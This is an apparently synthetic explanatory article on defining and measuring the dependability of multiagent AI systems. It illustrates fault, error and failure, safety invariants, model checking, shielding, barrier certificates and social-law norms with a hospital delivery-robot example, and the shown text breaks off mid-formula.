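# Defining and measuring the dependability of multiagent AI systems

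## What dependability means for a system of learning agents

A multiagent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a robot or a piece of software that observes part of its surroundings and chooses what to do next. In a multiagent AI system, at least some of the agents learned their behaviour from data, whereas agents in older systems followed rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include fleets of warehouse robots, self-driving cars at a junction and groups of chatbots that split up a programming job. Such a system is dependable if people can rightly rely on it. Seven properties describe dependability: robustness, safety, security, interpretability, reliability, cognitive trust and social norms. Privacy and fairness are often included too.

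To illustrate these terms, suppose that three robots carry medicines, blood samples and linen around a hospital. They learned to work together in a simulator, where they earned a shared reward for each delivery and lost some of it for each collision. On the wards they send one another short messages about blocked corridors and busy lifts. A dispatcher built on a large language model reads the requests that nurses type in ordinary English, decides which are urgent and sends a robot. The example is plausible, since service robots for patient care are one of three test cases in RobustifAI, a European research project that the University of Liverpool coordinates.

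### From reliability to dependability

By the early 1980s, engineers had extended the word "reliability" to include safety and integrity, so the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie chose "dependability" as the wider term and kept "reliability" for its narrow meaning. The concern is much older. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner advised giving the same computation to separate and independent computers, preferably ones that used different methods. Engineers applied the same idea to the first electronic machines, whose parts were unreliable, by comparing the results of duplicate units or taking a vote among three. A committee began work on a common vocabulary in 1980, Laprie produced a synthesis in 1985, and a 1992 book included deliberate attacks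 alongside accidents among the things that can go wrong.

The usual reference today is a later version of that work, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which gives two definitions of dependability. The original definition is the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted", which emphasises the need for justification. The alternative provides a criterion for judging whether a system is dependable, namely that it avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Real systems do fail, so without such a threshold none would qualify. "Service" means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine.

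They divide dependability into five attributes: availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), integrity (no improper alteration of the system) and maintainability (the ability to be repaired and modified). They treat confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure) as part of security, along with integrity and availability. A system has each attribute only to some degree and with some probability, and an application may not need all of them.

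### Fault, error, failure

The 2004 account distinguishes fault, error and failure, which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never reach a user.

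Suppose that no corridor in the robots' simulator had a glass door, leaving all three robots with a dormant fault in their perception. When the hospital installs a glass door, a reflection activates the fault in one robot, which adds a nonexistent obstacle to its map. This error is harmless so far, but the robot's policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed, leads it to announce that the corridor is blocked. The robot has now failed as a component, because it has given wrong information to its users, the other two robots. For them, the message is an external fault. One of them takes a longer route with a blood sample, which arrives too late to use, and the laboratory sees a failure of the whole system.

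Another robot could have broken the chain by checking the corridor, but this would help less than one might expect because its camera feeds a network with the same gap in its training. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults "related" because they share a cause and tend to produce similar errors. Lardner asked for independent computers that use different methods, but three robots trained in one simulator are not independent and use the same method.

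The vocabulary also applies fairly well to language models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a malformed tool call as an error the agent can recover from, and an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure whatever answer follows it. The paper uses "reliability" only for one attribute of dependability, and takes other papers on agents to mean dependability when they use the word more loosely. This looser usage is common. For example, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, warns that reliability "cannot be treated as a single property". In Laprie's terms, that describes dependability, of which reliability is a single attribute.

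### Two kinds of team

The three robots are a learned team, meaning a group of agents that learned their policies through multiagent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In the multiagent form, several agents do this at once in the same environment, often for a shared reward. The resulting neural networks encode the team's coordination, such as which robot gives way at the lift, in numerical weights rather than in rules written by a person.

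A language-model team consists of agents built on large language models that divide a task and exchange messages. A developer gives each agent its role in writing, and the underlying model learned most of its abilities from text, before it had these teammates. The hospital's dispatcher is one such agent, and it would be part of a team if it passed stock checks to a second model and replies to nurses to a third. People can read the messages in such a team, which is an advantage over the robots' signals, but ordinary language is ambiguous. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a vehicle that warns others to slow down because of road conditions. Each vehicle may interpret the warning differently and slow down in its own way. They also note that in joint planning the final strategy can depend on which agent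 proposes first.

### What learning and interaction change

Calling something a failure requires knowing what correct service would have been. Laprie's tradition always allowed that a specification might be wrong or inadequate, but learning agents often have no complete specification to begin with, only a reward or a prompt. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the British Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible but without cutting in. Human learners pick up the meaning from practice and from an instructor, but a machine needs something more explicit. The paper also finds that engineers can specify each robot in a swarm in the conventional way, but lack a specification for the behaviour that emerges from the robots' interaction, on which the swarm's performance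 depends.

Contracts are a standard way to build large software systems from specified parts. Each component guarantees that when it finishes, the conditions the next component needs in order to start will hold. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that this does not transfer directly to agents that take instructions in natural language, because prompts replace precisely typed interfaces and the same prompt can lead to different runs. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) makes a related distinction between technical systems, whose correctness can be stated as a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs, and non-technical systems, whose results a person has to interpret. For example, a program can check that a robot stays below its speed limit, but a person has to judge whether the dispatcher correctly understood a nurse's "when you get a chance".

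Interaction adds a further complication because each agent's environment includes the other agents. In Sifakis's terms, an agent controls its own actions and has to anticipate the others'. A specification may therefore depend on assumptions about how others will behave. The Highway Code, for example, asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, and Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that nobody can say what this requires without assuming something about what the other driver might do. If such assumptions fail, the whole system may become unsafe. This could happen in the hospital through routine maintenance: if one robot is replaced with a newer model that brakes later, the other two will be working in an environment they never trained in, even though nobody modified them.

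Errors also spread between agents. The 2004 account already describes the mechanism, in which one component's failure becomes another's external fault. Hu and colleagues describe how, in teams of language models, a hallucination (a fluent but false statement) can pass from one agent to the next as valid input and gain credibility each time an agent repeats it, whereas a faulty sensor reading does not become more convincing when it is copied. Agents that began with the right answer may give it up to agree with a mistaken majority. Hu and colleagues argue for a position using other people's results, so their paper shows that this can happen but not how often. They also cite work in which interaction made a team perform worse than a single agent, so good agents do not guarantee a good team. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a large study of faults in agent software, found that failures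 rarely remained within a single component.

Lindemann (2025) writes in lecture slides that researchers understand single learning-enabled agents fairly well, but that it is unclear how to design safe systems of several such agents. The reasons include the dependence between the agents' data and the large number of variables.

### The programme of Huang, Peng and Zhao

In *Dependable learning-enabled multiagent systems*, Huang, Peng and Zhao (2022) divide work on dependability by whether anyone can write down an explicit model of the agents and their environment. Where such a model is possible, they use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a stated property. They express these properties mainly in two logics. Temporal epistemic logic describes what agents know and when, for instance that a robot never enters a lift unless it knows the lift is empty. Strategy logic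 describes what agents can bring about, for instance that two robots can finish the day's deliveries whatever a third does.

Multiagent reinforcement learning is used for cooperative tasks where no explicit model is available. Neural networks that handle perception are treated separately, with verification of their safety and of their robustness against an adversarial agent, explanation methods, reliability assessment, and a safety argument, which is a structured case that the evidence supports a claim of safety. The hospital would need all of these methods, because its lift protocol and floor plan would be quite easy to model, but the cameras and the nurses' free text could hardly be modelled at all.

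The article's stated ultimate objective is to join formal methods, machine learning and reliability engineering, so it sets out a programme rather than a finished method. The Liverpool group's later work suggests how hard this is. Huang's page at the University of Liverpool describes exact verification of neural networks as the gold standard, but one that does not scale to networks in production use. Mathematical bounds on error came next but stayed loose for large models. The group then moved to statistical certificates for individual inputs, so for large networks statistics now does much of what proof was meant to do. The group is now extending certification to language models and agents.

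### Nine properties and where they came from

There is no settled list of the properties that make up dependability. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2021) evaluates a robot's policy for safety, resilience, robustness, detection and recovery. Lecture slides from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school (2021) reproduce two lists by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. Her list for trustworthy computing includes reliability, safety, security and privacy, and her list for trustworthy AI includes robustness, fairness and interpretability.

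The three oldest properties, reliability, safety and security, come from dependable computing. Reliability is the probability of correct service over a stated period or number of demands, under stated conditions of use. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, specified as forbidden events or as a limit on their probability and severity. Security is confidentiality, integrity and availability in the presence of a deliberate attacker. It had its own research community for decades before researchers combined its vocabulary with that of dependable computing.

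Robustness is how well a system keeps performing while something disturbs its inputs, actions, messages or surroundings. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a secondary attribute, dependability with respect to external faults. It became a main concern only with machine learning, where tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Resilience is how well a system recovers once the disturbance has ended. Machine learning also made interpretability a concern, meaning the degree to which a person can work out why the system acted as it did and predict what it will do.

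Agent theory, which models agents in terms of beliefs, goals and obligations, contributed two more concepts, cognitive trust and social norms. Cognitive trust is one agent's belief that another is able and willing to complete a given task, which may lead it to rely on the other. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) uses a version that includes only ability. Dependable computing defines trust as "accepted dependence", which doesn't require a belief. In this sense, a robot trusts another to the extent that it makes no provision for the other's failures. A social norm is a shared rule about what agents may or must do, whether a designer imposed it or it arose from interaction.

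Privacy and fairness come from law and ethics. Privacy is a limit on what others can learn about a person or agent from what the system reveals. Fairness is an acceptable distribution of benefits and burdens among agents or the people they serve. Both also have technical counterparts. Sifakis classes a privacy breach as a security failure, and notes that a computer's process scheduler is fair in a technical sense if it starves no process. Treating privacy breaches only as security failures seems too narrow, because a visitor may learn a patient's diagnosis without breaking into anything, just by watching which robot leaves the oncology pharmacy and where it stops.

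### Can behaviour settle the matter?

Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, instead divides the properties of agents into behavioural and cognitive ones. Behavioural properties can be defined on observed inputs and outputs. They are safety, security and progress, where progress means that the system does its job quickly enough and at reasonable cost. Cognitive properties concern the knowledge and reasoning behind a decision. They include normative properties (decisions conform to the applicable rules) and intent-directed ones (the agent chooses and plans its goals well, given what it knows). Social norms and cognitive trust fall mainly in the cognitive category.

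Sifakis claims that behaviour alone cannot generally establish a cognitive property. An agent that asserts that the Earth is flat may be lying or ignorant, and an observer cannot tell which without finding out what it knows. Similarly, when a human passes a driving test, examiners grant a licence because they assume abilities that the test barely covers, such as awareness of other drivers' intentions and judgement in unforeseen situations. A machine that passes has shown only that its outputs match a competent driver's under test conditions. This matters in practice because testers like to try the hardest cases and infer that easier ones will go well, and Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which AI driving agents were too inconsistent to support that inference.

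The opposing view is that one can measure only observable behaviour. This view has precedent in behaviourist psychology, and Laprie's definitions give it some support because they define service as behaviour as users perceive it. If two dispatchers would answer every possible request identically, patients are equally well off with either, and any property that distinguishes the dispatchers is irrelevant to the service. Any method for looking inside a system also ends in an observation, such as a log entry or a pattern of activity in a network.

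Nobody can try every possible request, so the dispute is about what justifies predictions about untried cases. A robot might cut in front of a patient's bed, for example, because it failed to detect the bed, or because it detected the bed and followed a policy that prioritises speed over giving way. The incident looks the same either way, but the repairs differ. This favours Sifakis, but not decisively, because an engineer could make the bed more conspicuous, or the delivery less urgent, and see which change stops the behaviour. These experiments are still observations of behaviour, and they can reveal far more than a driving test does.

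Sifakis proposes an architecture that stores goals, norms and knowledge explicitly, so that an assessor can read them. The robots' networks have no such store, and Sifakis acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to define cognitive properties rigorously for current AI systems, let alone validate them. For now, the argument is a good reason to distrust broad conclusions drawn from a passed test, but it offers little to measure instead.

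### Nine questions for the hospital

Five kinds of evidence can help assess the hospital team's dependability. A proof covers every case, but only within a model. An experiment shows the effect of a deliberate change. A statistical test estimates a rate for a given operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of demand the system meets in use. Simulations let many agents interact for a long time, but their value depends on how closely the simulator resembles the world. Records of deployed systems show how they behaved in actual use, but are available only afterwards and omit whatever nobody noticed.

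| Property | A question about the hospital team | Evidence that could help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How likely is an urgent sample to reach the laboratory within fifteen minutes? | Statistical tests, service records |
| Safety | Can two robots ever trap a person between them? | Proofs, incident records |
| Robustness | How many deliveries still arrive on time if one robot's messages drop out? | Experiments with injected faults |
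| Security | Can an outsider use the request form to divert controlled drugs? | Attack experiments, incident records |
| Interpretability | Can a technician work out why a robot waited at the lift, and whether it will wait there tomorrow? | Execution records, experiments with people |
| Cognitive trust | Does the dispatcher rely on a robot's report only as far as the robot's record warrants? | Proofs about formal models, experiments |
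| Social norms | Do the robots give way to beds, and did a designer impose that rule or did it emerge? | Proofs about formal models, simulations |
| Privacy | Can someone who watches the robots' routes infer a patient's treatment? | Leakage experiments |
| Fairness | Do remote wards wait longer than others for the same kind of delivery? | Simulations, service records |

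## Proofs of safety

A proof can show that two robots will never collide in runs of any length, but only within a mathematical model of the robots and their surroundings. A thousand test runs without a collision do not rule out a later one. Before attempting a proof, someone has to write down the model and define "safe" in it.

### Three definitions of safety

The usual model of a learned team is a Markov game. In the definition given in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), the game is in a state $s_t$ at each step $t$. The state is a full description of the situation at that moment. Each agent picks an action, and their choices together form the joint action $a_t$. A transition function $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents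 together.

The strictest definition of safety is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the team can reach. If $u$ is true in exactly the unsafe states, the invariant is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg u$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". The notation comes from temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. A team satisfies the invariant only if every sequence of states that could occur avoids $u$. A one-in-a-billion path to a collision breaks it just as surely as a likely one.

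A bound on probability is more forgiving:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\mathsf{F}\,u)\le\delta$$

Here $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability when the agents follow $\pi$, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable risk. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats safety as probabilistic in this way for agents built on language models, whose outputs are random. In practice the bound has to cover a stated period, such as one shift, because any fixed daily risk grows to near certainty over enough days.

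The third definition limits expected cost. A constrained Markov game adds a cost $C(s_t,a_t)$, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs, $d$ is the budget, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. This suits reinforcement learning, which already works with discounted sums, but it promises the least. Leaving the discount aside, a budget of 0.01 collisions per shift allows ten shifts in a thousand with one collision each, or one shift with ten. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start.

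Another weakness of averages is that a wide safety margin in some states can offset a violation in others, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. They therefore average $\max\{0,c\}$, where $c$ is positive for a violation and negative when there is a safety margin, so that any margin counts as zero. Setting $d=0$ in the cost limit would also rule out collisions, but they note that the most popular training methods become unstable at that limit.

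### Two robots at a crossing

Suppose two of the hospital's robots, A and B, share a crossing with room for one. Each robot is waiting at the crossing, inside it or clear of it, and both move at the same time. The invariant is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(i_A\wedge i_B)$, meaning that A and B are never both inside.

Suppose two robots share a crossing and each follows the rule "enter if the crossing is empty now". This rule is safe if the other robot stands still. If both are waiting, both see an empty crossing, enter and collide. Each robot relied on the crossing staying empty for one more step, but the other robot entered during that step.

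Giving robot A priority fixes this. A keeps its rule, while B enters only if the crossing is empty and A is not waiting. The robots cannot both enter in the same step, because A enters only from waiting and B stays put while A waits. Neither can enter while the other is inside, because both rules require an empty crossing. No step can therefore lead from a safe state to a collision, so if the robots start apart, the invariant always holds.

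A designer might prefer a more even-handed rule, under which each robot gives way to the other. This rule is also safe, but useless:

| Rule | What happens when both are waiting | Can they collide? | Does B get across? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter if empty | Both enter | Yes | Not safely |
| Enter if empty, but B gives way to A | A enters, then B | No | Yes, if A keeps moving |
| Enter if empty, but each gives way to the other | Both wait for ever | No | No |

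Proving the invariant does not reveal the fault in the last rule, because robots that never move cannot collide. Getting across is a separate property, $\mathsf{G}(w_B\to\mathsf{F}\,i_B)$, meaning that whenever B waits, it eventually gets inside. Even the priority rule lacks this property if A can break down while waiting.

### Model checking

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies model checking to learned policies for bridge maintenance, explains that a state is a value for each of the model's variables. The crossing has two variables with three values each, so it has nine states. The checker lists every state that can follow the starting state, then every state that can follow those, and so on until no new states appear. If it finds a state with both robots inside, it returns the path that led there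 as a counterexample, which is one step long under "enter if empty". If it never finds such a state, it has proved the invariant for this model.

For a learned team, the engineer first fixes the trained policies. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$P^\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

that is, for each joint action $a$, the chance that the team picks it times the chance that it leads to $s'$, added up over all joint actions. What remains is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with known probabilities, and the checker can calculate the exact probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

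Memory is the main obstacle to proving safety. In a gambling task in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025), checking the whole model at once worked for 23 agents, with 100,663,296 states, but ran out of memory at 24. That count is twelve times $2^{23}$, which is consistent with a model that doubles in size with each added agent. The paper's own method builds only the Markov chain that the trained policies produce. It handled more than 100 agents and proved that agent 1 never chose the riskier option. However, these agents take turns, so the proof does not cover cases like the robots at the crossing, which collide because they don't take turns.

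For language-model teams, one can check the code around the models. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a tool called AgentVerify, which represents the orchestration layer (the program that decides which agent runs next) as a finite-state machine. It treats the language model as an oracle that might return any of its possible answers at any time. In the hospital, such a check could prove that no robot leaves the pharmacy with a controlled drug before an approval message arrives, whatever the dispatcher writes, but not that the approval was sensible. *TraceFix* (2026) goes further by using counterexamples to repair the protocols agents use to coordinate.

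### Shielding

A shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agents learn and work. With a shield, nobody has to verify the neural network that proposes the actions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) traces shields in machine learning to papers from 2014 and 2018, and the earliest multiagent versions it reviews date from 2019.

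To build a shield, one starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that are safe at the moment, and repeatedly removes states that offer no safe way forward:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k : \text{some joint action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\,\}$$

When the set of states stops shrinking, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. The set has to be shrunk repeatedly because a state can be safe now but make a later unsafe state unavoidable, as when a robot is moving too fast to stop before a wall.

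A central shield monitors the whole team. When both robots are waiting at the crossing, it permits either to enter and blocks only the joint action in which both do. This requires constant communication and a single calculation that covers every agent. A divided shield instead gives each robot its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from the lists must be safe. Adalat and colleagues describe a case with the same structure as the crossing, in which limiting each robot to actions that are safe whatever the other does reduces both lists to "wait" and brings back the deadlock. If B is guaranteed to wait, as it can be under the rule of priority, A's list can contain both "wait" and "enter".

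Reasoning from such promises is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation $\langle A\rangle\,C\,\langle G\rangle$ means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ as long as assumption $A$ holds. Brorholt and colleagues applied it to a line of ten simulated cars, nine of them controlled by agents. A car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and in their model a damaged car can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Most of the cars therefore had no individual shield without an assumption about the car behind. For each car, the researchers assumed that the one behind would not hit it, starting from the rearmost car, which needed no assumption. It then took 6.5 seconds to compute a shield that every car could use. The computation of a central shield for only three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

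The shielded cars never crashed in evaluation, but they kept larger gaps, which the task penalised. Their lowest cost was 26,435, against 16,854 for unshielded cars that drove close together and risked crashing. In a simulated chemical plant with ten agents, the shielded team had the lower cost, 172 against 291. The shielded and unshielded teams also used different learning algorithms, so neither difference in cost can be attributed to the shield alone.

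The method of Brorholt and colleagues required an ordering of the agents in which none relied on a later one. Adalat and colleagues removed this restriction. In one of their tasks, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. The runner's shield can let it through only if the others promise to stay on their plates. Promises that depend on one another in a circle might be justified only by each other, so the method checks them all at once, using a shrinking set of the kind described above. For three of the six tasks, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety rule without such promises. Where ordinary divided shields did exist, agents earned more reward with the new shields, and nearly as much as with a central shield. The method still has to search for suitable promises, and in the largest tasks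 it tried up to 12,001 combinations and certified at most 390.

How well a shield works also depends on what each agent can see. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tested two robots that moved at random on a small grid with nine obstacles and could not communicate. Without a shield, 72.7% of runs ended in a collision. A cautious shield prevented all collisions, but both robots reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs, mostly because the shield kept them in place. A more permissive shield also prevented all collisions, and both robots reached their targets in 92.9% of runs. In these tests, the robots could see two cells around them. When they could see nothing, the permissive shield had no action it could guarantee to be safe in 32.5% of runs. With three robots that could see one cell, the figure was 41.4%.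 A team with no collisions may be working well, barely moving, or operating after its shield has run out of guaranteed actions, so a collision rate means little without the success rate.

Shields can also enforce a bound on probability. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In all these cases, the proof holds only if the model includes everything the environment might do and every other agent keeps to its own shield or promise. If the hospital added a fourth robot without a shield, the proof for the first three would no longer apply.

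### Barrier certificates for moving robots

Position and speed vary continuously, so a robot has too many states to list. A barrier certificate replaces the list with a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$, which is zero or more when the state is safe. It might be the distance to the nearest robot minus a required gap. *LEARN* (2025), a system for small flying robots, uses the standard condition

$$\dot h(x,v)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

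where $v$ is the control applied (such as an acceleration), $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robots may approach each other quickly while they are far apart, more slowly as the margin shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. At each moment a filter finds the control closest to the learned policy's choice that meets the condition.

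This works only if such a control exists, and it may not, because brakes have limits. A simple version for discrete steps requires $h_{k+1}\ge(1-\lambda)\,h_k$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the margin $h$ may halve at each step. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and decides ten times a second covers 1 metre per step, so the condition requires no braking until the margin falls below 2 metres. But if the car can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, it needs $10^2/(2\times 6)\approx 8.3$ metres to stop. By the time the filter starts braking, no permitted control can prevent the collision.

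Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) solve this in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by defining $B(x)$ as the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill from state $x$, and requiring $B_{k+1}\ge(1-\lambda)\,B_k$. If $B$ is not negative now, braking satisfies this condition, so the filter always has an allowed action. To divide the work among the vehicles, each one broadcasts its state and route once per step. All vehicles then calculate the same braking paths, and each may use up only its own share of the spare distance.

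The tests used simulated traffic, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, and learned policies whose training had been deliberately stopped early. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the provably safe states | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
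| Best barrier that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Accept the action or brake fully | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier along the braking path, central | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Barrier along the braking path, divided | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Preventing collisions did not slow the traffic here, because it allowed more vehicles to reach their exits. The central version performed only slightly better than the divided one, and with 20 or more vehicles it took longer than the tenth of a second available for each decision.

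Filtered policies also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers in a simulation of a real German roundabout. No vehicles collided and the median journey time fell by 14%, though the ride was about four times as jerky. Most of the time saved came from entering gaps that human drivers leave. A proof that vehicles won't collide does not show that they will follow social norms. The filter does not account for right of way, so a vehicle already on the roundabout sometimes had to brake for one pulling out, contrary to the Highway Code.

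The guarantee assumes that vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, that they start in a state from which a collision is avoidable, and that all of them cooperate and communicate without delay. The recorded traffic included no pedestrians or cyclists. The assumption of cooperation and communication would fail in a hospital, because patients do not transmit their routes.

Designing $h$ by hand is difficult, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate it. *GCBF+* (2024) did this for teams of up to 1,024 simulated agents, and Zhang and colleagues reached safety rates near 100% with three to seven agents whose laws of motion were not given to the algorithm. These are good experimental results, but the guarantee requires the condition to hold in every state, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve by learning. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance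 in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) explains that a network that sometimes overestimates the margin can label a dangerous state safe. Training the network to always underestimate the margin would restore the guarantee against the behaviour that the proof assumes, but would make the system more cautious.

### Large teams, cameras and wrong models

If each hospital robot has 1,000 combinations of position and task, three robots have a billion joint states and ten have $10^{30}$. Agents that see only part of their surroundings often need to remember what they saw earlier. A proof then also has to cover the internal state of their networks, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of project slides, states that symbolic verification does not scale to learning-enabled teams.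 It proposes verifying simpler models of the system and statistically estimating how much they differ from it.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the best way to handle the problem of size, because it replaces one enormous proof with many small ones. The ten-car example shows how much work this can save. Someone still has to find guarantees that are strong enough to be useful but weak enough for the agents to meet. Brorholt and colleagues chose theirs by hand and call this "an art".

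Cameras add another difficulty, because the proof for the crossing assumes that the robot knows whether the crossing is empty, and no formula defines which images show an empty crossing. An engineer can prove only the much narrower claim that small changes to a particular image do not change a network's answer. The model can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to vision, such as a wet floor that lengthens the braking distance or a message that arrives late. The proof is then still mathematically valid, but its assumptions no longer hold on the ward.

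Run-time monitoring addresses this by checking the assumptions while the system runs. Each robot could confirm that the other's last message is recent and that both are slowing down as the model predicts, and stop if either check fails. For language-model teams, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks each message against fixed conditions during a negotiation, which is faster but does not provide a proof about all possible states. A monitor helps only if it detects the problem in time and has a safe response available. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not in front of a fire door. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the policy will also fail to detect the glass door.

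## Formal models of social norms and trust

A designer who programs robot B to give way to robot A at the crossing has written a social norm by hand. In the early 1990s, computer scientists began studying whether a program could find such rules. Later work studied how an agent that joins a team could discover which rules are in force. Models of cognitive trust address a related problem, in which an agent that relies on another has to estimate whether the other can and will do its part. Models of norms and trust support exact proofs, but someone has to supply the possible norms or the agents' goals, and a trained neural network contains no readable list of either.

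### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a planned Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by individual members of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter between robots, and robots that negotiated each encounter as it arose might do little else. The alternative was a set of laws, such as "keep to the right", that every programmer obeys and expects the others to obey.

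Let $S$ be the set of states an agent can be in and $A$ the set of its actions. A social law is then a set of forbidden pairs

$$L\subseteq S\times A$$

where $(s,a)\in L$ means that no agent may take action $a$ in state $s$. Because $s$ describes only one agent, an action can have several results, depending on what the others do. A law narrows these down. Without traffic rules, a left turn at a junction might end in a completed turn or a collision, and with suitable rules only the completed turn remains.

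A law against all movement would prevent every collision, so Shoham and Tennenholtz also define when a law is useful. The designer picks a set $F$ of focal states that agents may need to travel between, such as a robot's pick-up and delivery points. The law is useful if, for every pair $s,s'\in F$, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from $s$ to $s'$ whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The rule that both robots give way at the crossing is safe but not useful. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions.

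They worked out several laws for robots on a grid of $n\times n$ cells. The crudest makes every robot move constantly around a single loop that passes through every cell. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot may have to travel the whole loop, about $n^2$ steps, to reach the cell just behind it. A better law, for robots that can see one cell away, lays a network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid takes about $t+2n$. With $n=100$ and ignoring smaller terms, a trip of 100 steps takes about 300, whereas the loop could take up to 10,000.

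Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which one must choose truth values that satisfy many clauses like "x or y or not z" at once. Each clause becomes a step along a path, and each of its three terms becomes an action that completes the step only if the law forbids the action for the opposite term. A law that lets an agent walk the whole path therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

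This difficulty matters less because a designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start work. The problem becomes tractable if an agent's state splits into a small number of components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each one. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) proposed minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among several useful laws.

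A norm should also concern something an agent controls. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) gives an example in which "do not collide" cannot be a norm, because agents do not directly control whether they collide. In the hospital, "do not enter an occupied crossing" would be a norm, and avoiding collisions would be its objective.

### Norms that change with circumstances

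A fixed set of forbidden actions cannot achieve every objective. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) show this in *Normative Multiagent Systems* with a supplier that makes one item at a time for two customers, who both keep asking for it. When both are waiting, a fixed norm can forbid serving the first customer, the second, or neither. If it forbids serving one of them, that customer never gets anything, and if it forbids neither, the supplier may still serve the same customer every time.

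The solution is to give the norm a memory. A dynamic normative system has four parts:

$$N=(Q,\delta_n,\delta_u,q_0)$$

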